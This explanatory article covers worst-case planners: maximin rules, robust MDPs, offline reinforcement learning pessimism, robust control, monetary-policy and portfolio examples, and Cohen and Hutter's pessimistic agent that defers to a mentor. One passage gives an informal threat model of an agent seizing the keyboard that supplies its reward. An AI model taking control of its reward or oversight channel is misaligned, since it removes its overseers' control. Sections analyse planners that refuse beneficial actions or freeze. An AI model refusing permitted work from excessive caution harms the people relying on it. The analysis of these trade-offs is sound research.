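# Overconservatism, paralysis and unsafe inaction in worst-case planners

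## What a worst-case planner is

A worst-case planner is a decision-making program that considers several rival descriptions of how the world might respond to its actions, and picks the plan whose worst result across them is best. Designers use one when mistakes would have serious consequences and no single description can be fully trusted. However, worst-case planners tend to do nothing or to repeat what somebody has done before, which makes them less useful and, when inaction is dangerous, less safe. Researchers disagree about what to do about this. Some think the caution is worth these drawbacks, some blame the way designers choose the descriptions, and others want the planner to average over the descriptions and learn as it acts.

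### Policies, values and world models

Take a robot arm that has to move a cube to a marked spot. The arrangement of arm and cube at any moment is the *state*, and the motor command that follows is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that supplies an action, or odds over several actions, for every situation the arm may meet. In the most general case the rule may draw on everything that has happened so far. Each step brings a *reward*, a number that the designer attaches to outcomes. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it as an expected discounted sum, which in simplified notation reads:

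$$V(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

M stands for a *world model*, which predicts what will follow from each action and may be learned from data or written by hand. Value depends on both the policy and the model. A firm grip on the cube has high value under a model in which the gripper holds, and low value under one in which it slips. The single best-guess model is called the *nominal model*.

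### Why anyone plans for the worst case

The obvious way to plan, picking the policy with the highest value under a nominal model, also favors policies whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares a hundred plans, each truly worth 0.5, using a model whose estimates are off by up to 0.2 in either direction. The top-ranked plan will probably have an estimate near 0.7 but deliver 0.5. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to choose one that the model overestimates. Researchers call this *model exploitation*, and *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models, treats it as the central weakness of learning by planning inside a model.

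*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a cube-moving task in which one world model predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. Better search could not help, because the error was in the model. The remedy was to run the planner, collect its rollouts, including the failures, retrain the model on them, and then retrain the planner. After two such rounds with a different world model, the planner's score in the harder setting rose from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent. But this remedy requires new trials, many of which have to fail. If the planner were treating a patient or flying an aircraft, its designer would want protection against errors that nobody has found yet.

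A proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that such errors are hard to avoid. The paper calls two models exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the first model but lower under the second. Over the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof doesn't show that a planner would ever encounter such a reversal or lose much by it. The paper's bound on the reversal's size is more informative. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the model's next-step probabilities are off by at most 1 per cent (in total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any event), the bound is about 0.8 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, but about 50 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99. The same small error may therefore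 ruin a far-sighted planner while doing only modest harm to a short-sighted one.

### The maximin rule

A worst-case planner replaces the nominal model with an *uncertainty set*, the collection of world models it treats as possibly true. If the gripper held the cube in 70 of 100 recorded tries, the nominal model puts the probability of success at 0.7, while an uncertainty set might include every probability from 0.6 to 0.8. Grand-Clément describes sets like this, with intervals that the designer can make wider for estimates based on fewer observations.

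Writing U for the uncertainty set, the planner then solves:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in U}\ V(\pi, M)$$

With this formula, the planner scores each policy by its value under the model in the set where that policy does worst, then chooses the policy with the highest score. This is the *maximin* rule. Writers who count costs instead of rewards minimise the maximum cost, which is equivalent.

The rule guarantees that the chosen policy's expected return will be at least its worst-case value over the set, provided that the true world lies in the set. Researchers often describe the rule as a game in which the planner chooses a policy and an adversary, "Nature", then picks the model that gives that policy the lowest expected return. The adversary is a way to picture the minimum, and the rule does not assume that the world is hostile.

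One of Grand-Clément's examples shows that maximin does not rule out learning while acting. A traveller repeatedly returns to the same fork, where one branch gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The uncertainty set holds two models that disagree about which branch is which. Always going left has a worst case of zero, and so does always going right. Without memory, the best policy is to toss a coin at every visit, which finds the good branch half the time under either model. With memory, the traveller can do better by tossing the coin once, seeing where that branch leads, and taking the good branch on every later visit. In this example, however, both branches are equally untried and a wrong turn loses only one round's reward.

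### The pessimism level

How cautious the planner is depends on how much the set includes, which is determined by the *pessimism level*. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives one version of this number, β, for an idealised agent that assigns each world model a probability. The agent adds models to the set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, and ignores the rest.

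Suppose there are two models and two actions:

| | Model A (probability 0.93) | Model B (probability 0.07) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| New action | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 |

At β = 0.90, model A alone covers enough belief, so the set contains only model A. Under model A, the new action is worth 0.9 and the known action 0.5, so the planner takes the new one. At β = 0.95, the set must also include model B, which lowers the new action's worst-case value to 0.2. The known action is still worth 0.5, so the planner chooses it, even though the new action is much better on average.

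The decision stays the same as β rises from 0.90 until it reaches 0.93, where it flips. A model's probability only determines whether it enters the set. Once model B is in, its 7 per cent counts for as much as model A's 93. At β = 0.95, the planner would refuse the new action however large its reward under model A. Whether the refusal is a mistake depends on what the numbers stand for. If 0.2 means a slow afternoon in a warehouse, giving up 0.35 on average to avoid it looks like *overconservatism*, which means giving up more performance than the protection requires. If 0.2 means a death, the refusal is easier to defend, because the scale probably understates the loss.

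### Three fields that plan this way

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines and processes whose exact behaviour is uncertain. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe how control theorists began to shift their main attention from optimality to robustness more than twenty years earlier. They did so partly because a controller can be optimal for its model and still be fragile. Engineers already knew that one type of optimal controller tolerates a fixed amount of error in the model before the system becomes unstable. Doyle, in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, showed by counterexample that there is no such guarantee when the controller has to estimate the state of the system from noisy measurements. H-infinity control, one main response to this fragility, traditionally looks for the controller with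 the best worst-case performance over all parameter configurations (*Robust H2/H-infinity control under stochastic requirements*, 2025). Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, call the worst-case approach the cornerstone of robust control design but argue against accepting it blindly.

Robust Markov decision processes apply the same idea to step-by-step decisions. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the single table with an uncertainty set of tables, and its solution is the maximin policy. As Suilen, Badings and colleagues show in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the designer can let the probabilities vary independently across states or actions (a "rectangular"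 set) or tie them together, and can keep them fixed over time or let them change at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, studied these processes because optimal policies are very sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. Their algorithm finds the robust policy with little more computation than the ordinary one requires. They also warned that a badly shaped set, such as one built from separate intervals, can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies, so the complaint of overconservatism is about as old as the practical algorithms.

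Offline reinforcement learning supplies most of the recent experiments. Reinforcement learning usually finds a policy by trial and error, but the offline kind learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain its appeal with settings such as clinical trials and online teaching, where no good simulator of the people involved exists and a learner's early mistakes would affect real patients or students. The planner cannot test a doubtful estimate, so an option may look best only because the record holds a few lucky cases of it. To address this, Jiang and Xie compute a range of possible values for each option and choose the option whose range has the highest lower end. If the ranges contain the true values, the chosen option is worse than the best one by at most the gap between the best option's true value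 and the lower end of its range. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this sort of conservatism as the field's dominant design principle, although they argue for loosening it.

In methods that learn a world model, pessimism commonly takes one of two forms, according to *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026). Some methods set up a game against Nature, as in a robust Markov decision process. Others apply an *uncertainty penalty*, a deduction from predicted reward that grows with the planner's uncertainty about an action. A planner with a penalty need not list any models, and its pessimism level is the weight on the deduction. Both forms have much the same side effect, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for penalty methods. The resulting policy avoids poorly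 recorded options even when their true value may be high.

### Inaction and the status quo

People may call a planner paralysed for either of two behaviours. *Inaction* means taking the null action: sending no command, stopping, or declining a request. A *status-quo policy* continues the behaviour already on record, which may involve a lot of action. For example, a program that controls a sedation pump might learn from the records of a ward where nurses adjust the dose every hour. Its status-quo policy would be to keep adjusting the dose, whereas inaction would be to leave the pump alone all night.

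The maximin formula contains no term for either behaviour. It favours actions that every model in the set rates as tolerable, so the result depends on where the models came from. Offline methods build their models from recorded data, so they favour actions that appear in the data. Jiang and Xie describe pessimism as staying within the current data distribution, and Cohen and Hutter say its purpose is to discourage novelty. Ni and colleagues define the "behavioural support" of a state as the set of actions that appear there in the data with more than some small frequency. If no nurse in the data ever left the pump alone overnight, doing so lies outside the support, and a pessimistic program has as much reason to avoid it as to avoid an untested drug. If a designer instead writes the models by hand and gives the null action the same modest value in all of them, that action takes the place of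 the known action in the table above, and the planner falls back on doing nothing.

The same maximin rule can produce a car that drives as its human drivers drove or a car that brakes to a halt in a motorway lane. Much of the dispute over worst-case planning depends on this difference. A record of safe operation is evidence for continuing to operate in the same way, but it may contain nothing about what happens when the machine stops, so the accident figures for the first car are little evidence of how safe the second is.

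## Why a worst-case planner often chooses to do nothing

A worst-case planner sticks to an old habit or does nothing when the value of that choice varies little across the uncertainty set and the values of the alternatives vary a lot. People disagree about whether this is a fault, but they mostly agree on the arithmetic. The same arithmetic shows when pessimism instead makes a planner act more forcefully than it would if it trusted its best guess.

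### New actions have wider ranges

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward between 0 and 1 for every parcel it moves. It has moved 400 parcels with its old grip, for an average reward of 0.50, and 4 parcels with a new grip, for an average of 0.80. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, implies with 95 per cent confidence that a grip's true average lies within about 1.36/√n of its recorded average after n independent tries. The lowest plausible value of each grip is therefore:

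$$\text{lowest plausible value} = \text{recorded average} - \frac{1.36}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The lowest plausible value is 0.43 for the old grip and 0.12 for the new one. A planner that used the recorded averages would switch grips, but a worst-case planner keeps the old one. The new grip would need 14 tries at the same average before its lowest plausible value exceeded the old grip's, and the worst-case planner won't collect them because it never uses the new grip. An untried grip has a lowest plausible value of 0, however well it would work. Over a long plan, these margins can compound until a robot in a crowd has no acceptable route and freezes.

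Because every model in the set counts equally, the planner may give up a large gain to avoid a small loss. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor describe a choice between an action that pays 5 under every model and one that pays 8 under the nominal model (the best guess) but 4 under the least favourable model. A worst-case planner takes the 5, giving up 3 under the nominal model to avoid losing 1 under the least favourable one. Xu and Mannor warn that a plan chosen this way may perform poorly under all the models.

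The option with the narrow range is sometimes the active one. In another of Xu and Mannor's examples, a planner has to decide at each stage whether to replace a machine or keep it running. The replacement cost is known exactly, but the running cost is known only to within a margin that grows as the machine wears. Assuming the worst makes an old machine look more expensive to run but doesn't change the cost of replacing it, so it pushes the planner towards replacement.

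Often, though, the best-understood action is the one the planner took last time. Sack (1998), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and Gradual Monetary Policy*, modelled a Federal Reserve that learns how strongly its interest rate affects the economy from the results of its recent choices. It learns most about rates close to the present one, so it becomes less certain of the effect as it moves the rate further away. The best policy in the model is to adjust the rate gradually. Sack's central bank weighs probabilities instead of using the maximin rule, but, like the robot, it is less certain about actions further from the one it understands best.

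### The investor who stays out of the market

Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, found a similar effect in finance. An investor who judges each trade by its worst expected result will neither buy nor sell an asset over a range of prices.

Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, illustrate the result with an asset that pays either 1 or 3, an example they take from Mukerji and Tallon. The investor thinks the high payoff has a probability of at least 0.4 and the low payoff a probability of at least 0.3. The probability of the high payoff, p, therefore lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and the expected payoff, 1 + 2p, lies between 1.8 and 2.4. At a price of q, the investor has three options. (Selling short means selling a borrowed share now and paying for it later, which is profitable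 if the payoff turns out lower than the price.)

| Position | Expected gain | Least favourable p | Worst expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one share | 1 + 2p − q | 0.4 | 1.8 − q |
| Sell one share short | q − 1 − 2p | 0.7 | q − 2.4 |
| No position | 0 | any | 0 |

Buying beats doing nothing only if the price is below 1.8, and selling short only if it is above 2.4. At any price in between, the investor takes no position. An investor with a single estimate of p, say 0.55, would expect a payoff of 2.1. She would buy at any price below that, sell at any price above it, and take no position only at exactly 2.1.

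Risk aversion doesn't explain the gap. A risk-averse investor prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value, so she likes a trade whose worst expected gain is negative even less than a risk-neutral investor would. If the worst expected gain is positive, she will still make a small enough trade, because risk shrinks faster than expected gain as the trade gets smaller. Risk aversion limits how much she trades once the price leaves the interval, but the interval's edges stay at 1.8 and 2.4.

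The investor's minimum probabilities for the two outcomes add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 assigned to neither. The width of the interval is this 0.3 multiplied by the difference between the two payoffs, 2, which gives 0.6. Chateauneuf and Ventura prove that a no-trade interval of this kind still exists under weaker assumptions than Dow and Werlang made. The investor must still be risk-averse or risk-neutral, but the minimum probabilities of an event and its opposite need only add up to no more than 1. The interval shrinks to a single price when the two probabilities add up to exactly 1 for every event.

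The investor rejects buying because p might be 0.4 and rejects selling because p might be 0.7, although p cannot be both. At a price of 2.1, one of the two trades has a positive expected gain unless p is exactly 0.55. She knows this but refuses both because she cannot tell which trade it is.

Dow and Werlang's investor looks paralysed only because she starts with cash. If she instead owned one share when the price was 2.1, keeping it would have a worst expected value of 1.8 and selling it would bring in 2.1 for certain, so she would sell it and then stop trading. Under the maximin rule she chooses the position whose value doesn't depend on p, wherever she starts.

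With several risky assets, the effect on total holdings is less predictable. Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, found that an investor who allows for model error may put a larger share of wealth into risky assets overall than the standard rule for risk-averse investors recommends. With two risky assets, the investor holds more of one and less of the other.

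### When an action may help or harm

A planner may also do nothing because it cannot tell which way an action will work. Take an autopilot on a boat that is x degrees off course. Left alone, the error is multiplied by a at each step. A rudder command of size u changes it by b times u, so the next error is:

$$x_{\text{next}} = a x + b u$$

The autopilot knows a, but knows only that b lies between b₀ − r and b₀ + r. Here b₀ is the nominal value and r acts as the pessimism level. The value of b may also change at every step, so seeing what one command did does not settle what the next will do. The planner chooses u to make the largest possible error at the next step as small as possible:

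$$\min_u\ \max_b\ |a x + b u| \;=\; \min_u\ \big(\,|a x + b_0 u| + r|u|\,\big)$$

On the right, the first term is the error that would remain if b equalled b₀, and the second is the most that a difference between b and b₀ could add. Each unit of correction adds r to the second term and takes b₀ off the first, until the first reaches zero at u = −ax/b₀. If r is less than b₀, every unit up to that point lowers the worst case, so the planner applies the full correction. If r is greater than b₀, even the first unit raises the worst case, so the planner leaves the rudder alone.

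Suppose the error grows by 20 per cent a step on its own (a = 1.2) and b₀ = 1. At r = 0.5, the full correction multiplies the error by at most 0.6, so the boat returns to its course. At r = 0.9, the worst factor is 1.08. The error might grow even with the correction, but the planner still applies it because doing nothing would multiply the error by 1.2. At r = 1.1, the planner does nothing, so the error grows by 20 per cent at every step and is about six times as large after ten steps.

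The planner switches to doing nothing when the uncertainty set first includes a rudder that works backwards. At r = 1.1, b may be anywhere from −0.1 to 2.1. The full correction would remove the error completely under the nominal model, but if b is −0.1, it multiplies the error by 1.32, compared with 1.2 for no correction. Even a twelfth of the full correction would multiply the error by 1.21 in the worst case. The planner therefore does nothing, although the error is then certain to grow by 20 per cent.

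The autopilot is in the same position as the investor. At a price of 2.1, each share she bought or sold short had an expected gain between −0.3 and +0.3. In both cases, the effect of a unit of action may be positive or negative, so for each direction, the set includes a model under which moving that way makes things worse.

### When every action has the same worst value

When r = b₀ exactly, the autopilot's formula gives every correction, from none to the full amount, the same worst growth factor of 1.2, so the maximin rule ranks them equally.

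With a wide enough uncertainty set, every action can tie. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the designer includes every possible model. For each policy, including permanent inaction, the set then contains a model in which the reward is 0 at every step. Every policy therefore has a worst-case value of 0, so all of them satisfy the maximin rule equally well. The planner's choice then depends on some detail outside the rule, such as the order in which the program lists its actions. The planner may do nothing if the null action comes first, or do anything if the program breaks ties at random.

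Making a planner more pessimistic doesn't always make it more cautious. The planner prefers inaction only if inaction has a higher worst-case value across its set of models than every other action. This can happen when a designer gives inaction the same modest value in every model.

Less obvious ties occur when two policies do equally well in the worst case but differ in other cases. Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution*, derived interest-rate rules for a central bank that does not learn about the economy. He notes that a rule with learning might match his rule in the worst case and do better under other models. The maximin criterion alone would not favour the rule with learning.

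Xu and Mannor's method would break ties like these. It scores each policy by a weighted average of its value under the nominal model and its worst value. Among policies with the same worst value, even a small weight on the nominal model therefore favours the one that does best if the designer's best guess is right. They can compute the best policies for all possible weights when only the rewards are uncertain. Uncertain transition probabilities make this harder, because the best action may depend on how the planner reached its current state. In their example, a safe action yields 5, while a riskier one yields 8 under the nominal model and 4 under the worst-case model. One route leads to this choice only under the worst-case model, so a planner that arrives that way should take the safe action. Another route leads there under both models. With equal weights, the riskier action then scores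 8 + 4 against 5 + 5, so the planner should take it.

### When uncertainty calls for larger moves

Pessimism can also make a planner act more strongly, as economists found when they studied how central banks should set interest rates. The traditional advice was to be cautious. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) showed that when a policymaker does not know how the economy will respond, the best policy can differ significantly from the best policy under certainty. *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World* (Reinhart, 2003) states the resulting principle that a central bank unsure how strongly its instrument affects spending should move it less than if it were sure. Alan Blinder, a former central banker, described the practice as working out the right response while ignoring uncertainty, and then doing less. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary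 Policy* (1999), he thought this extremely wise but admitted that the result was not robust.

Brainard's policymaker is a Bayesian planner, which averages over the possibilities instead of preparing for the worst. The autopilot shows how much this matters. Suppose it tries to minimise the expected square of the next error, and b has mean b₀ and variance s². The expected square, and the command that minimises it, are:

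$$(a x + b_0 u)^2 + s^2 u^2, \qquad u = -\frac{a\, b_0\, x}{b_0^2 + s^2}$$

The last term of the expected square is the price of acting with an uncertain instrument. It grows with the square of the command, so it is negligible for a small correction and heavy for a large one. The Bayesian planner therefore trims its correction but never cuts it to zero while b₀ is positive. The worst-case planner's penalty, r|u|, is substantial from the first unit. If b is equally likely to take any value in its range, the two planners apply these shares of the full correction:

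| r (with b₀ = 1) | Worst-case planner | Bayesian planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 79% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 71% |

The worst-case planner acts more boldly than the other planner as long as the sign of the effect is certain, and becomes more cautious only when the uncertainty set includes an effect of the wrong sign.

Giannoni notes a limit to Brainard's result, which holds when shocks to the economy are not too strongly correlated with the strength of the policy's effect. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) raises a different objection. In its basic model, a cautious central bank ends up changing the interest rate by as much as a bank that ignored the uncertainty would, and inflation is further from its target. If people take time to learn what has caused the inflation, the bank can begin cautiously but must eventually set the same rate.

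Giannoni was one of several economists who replaced the average with the worst case. This approach is attractive because policymakers often find it difficult to give each scenario a precise probability. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2011) reviews the approach and its critics' objections. Giannoni's central bank wants to keep inflation and output steady but also dislikes large swings in the interest rate. It is unsure how strongly spending responds to the interest rate and how strongly inflation responds to spending. Giannoni gave each of these responses a range based on a 95 per cent confidence interval from American data and looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss.

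With the response to output fixed at 0.5, the best rule under the nominal model raises the interest rate by about 2.2 points for each point of inflation, while the worst-case rule raises it by about 8.3. Under the least favourable model, switching to the worst-case rule cuts the loss from 3.30 to 3.02. If the nominal model is correct, the switch raises the loss from 2.28 to 2.46, mainly because the interest rate swings more. Giannoni cites similar findings by Onatski and Stock, who used a model in which the public does not look ahead.

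In Giannoni's model, a central bank gets a more predictable result by offsetting a shock than by doing nothing. A shock changes the interest rate that would keep the economy steady, and only the gap between that rate and the actual one affects spending and inflation. If the bank closed the gap completely, both would stay on target under every model it considers. The damage from leaving its rate alone would depend heavily on how strongly spending and inflation respond to the gap. The bank dislikes interest-rate swings, so it stops short of closing the gap, but it closes more of it when it considers models in which the remaining gap does more damage.

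A change to the autopilot example gives the same result. Suppose b is known to be 1, a is known only to lie between 0.9 and 1.5, and the autopilot minimises the sum of the squares of the next error and the rudder command. A planner that uses the nominal value a = 1.2 chooses the command −0.6x. The worst-case planner plans for a = 1.5 and chooses −0.75x, so it steers 25 per cent harder. If the autopilot minimised only the squared error, both planners would apply the full correction of −1.2x.

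Uncertainty can lead a planner to act more aggressively even if it does not plan for the worst. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, Söderström (2002) found that a Bayesian central bank that is unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more aggressively, because this reduces uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about other parameters made the bank's response weaker. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to work by Craine in 1979 and says that Brainard's caution is still generally right when the uncertainty is about how policy affects the economy.

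These two kinds of uncertainty have opposite effects in the autopilot's equation. The unknown b is multiplied by the command, so a planner that is unsure of its own influence has a reason to do less, because a larger command makes the next error harder to predict. The unknown a is multiplied by the error, so a planner that is unsure how quickly a problem will grow has a reason to do more, because shrinking the error now reduces the effect of a later.

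However, if the planner cannot rule out that its action will backfire, it will not act just because the problem grows faster. In Giannoni's numerical example, a higher interest rate reduces inflation under every model in the set. The first autopilot had no such guarantee about its rudder, and it did nothing whenever r was greater than b₀, whatever the value of a. In that case it would leave the rudder where it was even if the heading error were about to double at every step.

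## The view that caution is worth its price

Defenders of worst-case planning accept that it makes a planner pass up good actions, but they think this is justified when one mistake could be disastrous and nobody can list the possible mistakes in advance. Cohen and Hutter point out that designers could program an agent to avoid every bad outcome if they could define them all, but in a complicated enough environment they cannot. An agent that never does anything unprecedented will avoid disasters that nobody foresaw, though it will also miss some unforeseen improvements.

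Trial and error doesn't solve this problem, because some mistakes are irreversible. Cohen and Hutter cite their earlier result that an agent cannot behave safely if it is guaranteed to eventually perform as well as possible in every environment. Roughly speaking, it would have to try everything to be sure it hadn't missed a better option.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems as dangerous as aircraft, nuclear plants or medical devices should have to meet strict safety standards, as those technologies do, with the developer responsible for showing that the system is safe. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. However, they credit that improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of bridges, so the example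 supports better models at least as much as it supports caution.

### How Cohen and Hutter's agent works

Cohen and Hutter's idealised agent has unlimited computing power and a countable collection of world models, one of which must be true. The models may depend on the whole history, so the agent need not ever see the same situation twice. At every step, it does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each model in light of everything that has happened so far.
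2. It redraws its uncertainty set, taking the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β.
3. It finds the maximin policy over the set. The worst-case value of that policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the agent's *pessimistic value*.
4. It either takes the action that this policy recommends or lets a *mentor* choose the action. The mentor is a human or an existing program that the designers trust.

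Two things can make the agent ask the mentor. One is a sign that the mentor would do better. The agent keeps a second collection of models, which describe how the mentor might behave, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. It draws one mentor model and one world model at random, favouring more probable models, and estimates the value of the mentor's policy in that world. If this estimate exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the agent asks the mentor. For example, if the estimate is 0.9, the pessimistic value is 0.5 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent will ask with a probability of 20 per cent.

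The other trigger is a pessimistic value of zero, which always makes the agent ask the mentor. The mentor therefore settles the ties described earlier, which the maximin rule would leave to chance.

The mentor takes actions instead of watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. Cohen and Hutter explain that a supervisor might not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions on their own.

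### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The main safety theorem concerns any event that has not happened yet. Take a cleaning robot that has never mixed two particular chemicals. Its world models include the true one, which correctly predicts what mixing them would do, and a doomed twin, which makes exactly the same predictions until the robot mixes the chemicals and then predicts a reward of zero for ever. The agent has such a twin for every event that is simple enough to detect within some limit on computational complexity, because its collection includes every model up to that limit.

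Until somebody mixes the chemicals, no observation can distinguish the true model from its twin, so the ratio of their probabilities, c, does not change. The models outside the uncertainty set have a combined probability of less than 1 − β, so if the twin's probability is higher than that, the twin must be in the set. Any plan that begins by mixing the chemicals then has a worst-case value of zero. The robot prefers a plan with a positive worst-case value if there is one and otherwise asks the mentor, so it does not mix the chemicals on its own initiative.

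The mentor can lift this restriction by mixing the chemicals. If rewards continue afterward, the twin's prediction was wrong, so the twin's probability drops to zero and it no longer limits what the robot does.

The argument applies equally to an explosion and to a better method of cleaning floors, because it doesn't define "bad" and so can't separate harmful new events from helpful ones. In a corollary they label "Change is useless", Cohen and Hutter show that, by the agent's own pessimistic estimate, an unprecedented event is very probably of no use for gaining further reward.

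Cohen and Hutter also suggest, informally and without claiming to have settled the matter, that pessimism could stop an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose operators type in the reward at a keyboard. The agent may have one model in which reward is whatever number arrives from the keyboard and another in which it is the operators' satisfaction. An agent that averages over the two might find it worthwhile to take over the keyboard to learn which model is right. A worst-case planner with both models in its set would assign the takeover no more value than it has under the second model, which is presumably very little.

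### How pessimistic the agent has to be

The twin could still drop out of the set through bad luck. A run of misleading observations might favour some rival of the true model and lower the probabilities of the true model and its twin together. A standard result about fair bets limits this risk. The chance that the true model's probability will ever fall to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. If w is the true model's starting probability, the twin's is c·w, and the theorem follows:

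$$P(\text{agent never causes the event first}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

The guarantee covers the agent's entire lifetime. But if the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, β has to be extremely close to 1:

| β | Guaranteed probability of avoiding the event |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | no guarantee |
| 0.999999 | no guarantee |
| 0.9999999 | 90% |
| 0.99999999 | 99% |

For 99 per cent assurance, 1 − β can be no more than a hundredth of c·w, which puts β within 10⁻⁸ of 1.

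The guarantee is stronger than the formula suggests because it can cover many events at once. As long as the true model's probability doesn't fall too far, the agent avoids every unprecedented event for which c is at least as large as the value used in the calculation. A designer worried about a thousand such events therefore doesn't need a higher β than one worried about a single event.

Cohen and Hutter reply to the worry about small w that the mentor could take all the actions for a while before the agent begins. The true model would gain probability, and the agent could start from the updated probabilities. If this raised w to 0.5 and c were one in a thousand, 99 per cent assurance would require β to be within 5 × 10⁻⁶ of 1. The mentor's demonstrations cannot raise c, though, because the true model and its twin predict them equally well. If the agent starts by giving simple models higher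 probability, c will also tend to be smaller for events that take longer to describe, so subtle disasters require the most pessimism. A designer also cannot calculate c for a disaster that nobody has imagined, so in practice somebody would have to guess how high to set β and then resist pressure to lower it.

### What the agent achieves

Cohen and Hutter conclude that this agent's pessimism is "not crippling" to the pursuit of reward. They prove that, with probability 1, its policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability that it asks the mentor tends to zero.

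The proof relies on the agent continuing to ask the mentor. As long as the mentor might do much better, the agent hands over control with some positive probability, so it keeps seeing the results of the mentor's actions. Models that predict these results badly lose probability and leave the set. The remaining models come to predict them correctly, and the worst-case value of acting like the mentor rises to its true value. Since the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, it must then do at least as well as the mentor. Doomed twins can stay in the set, but they lower the worst-case value only of plans that involve their particular events.

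The agent can also do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, in a world where heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. The mentor averages 0.75. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, so it averages more. It can do this because the mentor has already tried both actions many times. A high β does make the agent unlikely to take an action that the mentor would never take.

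For complicated environments, Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument. They ask how often people fail to exploit a pattern that, given what they have seen, is 99 per cent likely to be real. Their hesitant answer is "very often", and they expect an agent with β = 0.99 to exploit such patterns. But that agent is much less pessimistic than the one in the safety calculation. If c·w is one in a million, an agent with β = 0.99 has no safety guarantee, while an agent with the 99 per cent guarantee would have to consider rival explanations with a combined probability of only about one in a hundred million. A pattern that is 99 per cent likely to be real is not nearly certain enough for the second agent to exploit. Training by the mentor would narrow the gap by raising w, but the informal case for high performance and the formal case for safety still concern agents with very different values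 of β.

### Limits of the theorem

The performance results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as time goes to infinity. They don't limit how long the agent might depend on its mentor, which could be a week or a thousand years. They hold for every β below 1, so they also don't show how much longer a very pessimistic agent would take. Cohen and Hutter explain that a limit on total losses is impossible in general environments, because an agent can fall into a trap it never escapes. They note that Kosoy (2019) obtained such a limit under stronger assumptions, including a finite set of models and an expert mentor.

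Nobody could run the agent in a realistic environment. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it by scoring every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards, up to the point where later rewards hardly matter. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, it has to plan 459 steps ahead. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, that makes more than 10⁴¹⁴ sequences. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the same properties, but the theorem doesn't cover approximations.

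The agent also needs a mentor who is present and competent. The theorem limits only what the agent does on its own, so it offers no protection if the mentor causes the disaster. The performance guarantee is only as good as the mentor's performance. And the mentor has to choose an action within a single time step, which is easy if a step lasts a day but hard if the agent is driving a car. If nobody answers when the pessimistic value is zero, all the agent's actions are tied again.

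### Guardrails and wrongly rejected plans

Later proposals apply the same caution in a separate check, or *guardrail*. Any planner, even a reckless one, may suggest an action, and the guardrail rejects it if it looks too dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues call one family of designs "guaranteed safe AI". These designs have three components. A world model predicts the system's effects, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof or a numerical bound to show that the system meets the specification.

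Some of these designs are close to worst-case planning. Since nobody can predict people precisely, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could include a set of ways each person might behave, with the verifier checking the specification against all of them. They also discuss specifications that are sufficient for safety but not necessary. One example, a requirement that the system have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world, rules out many harmless plans.

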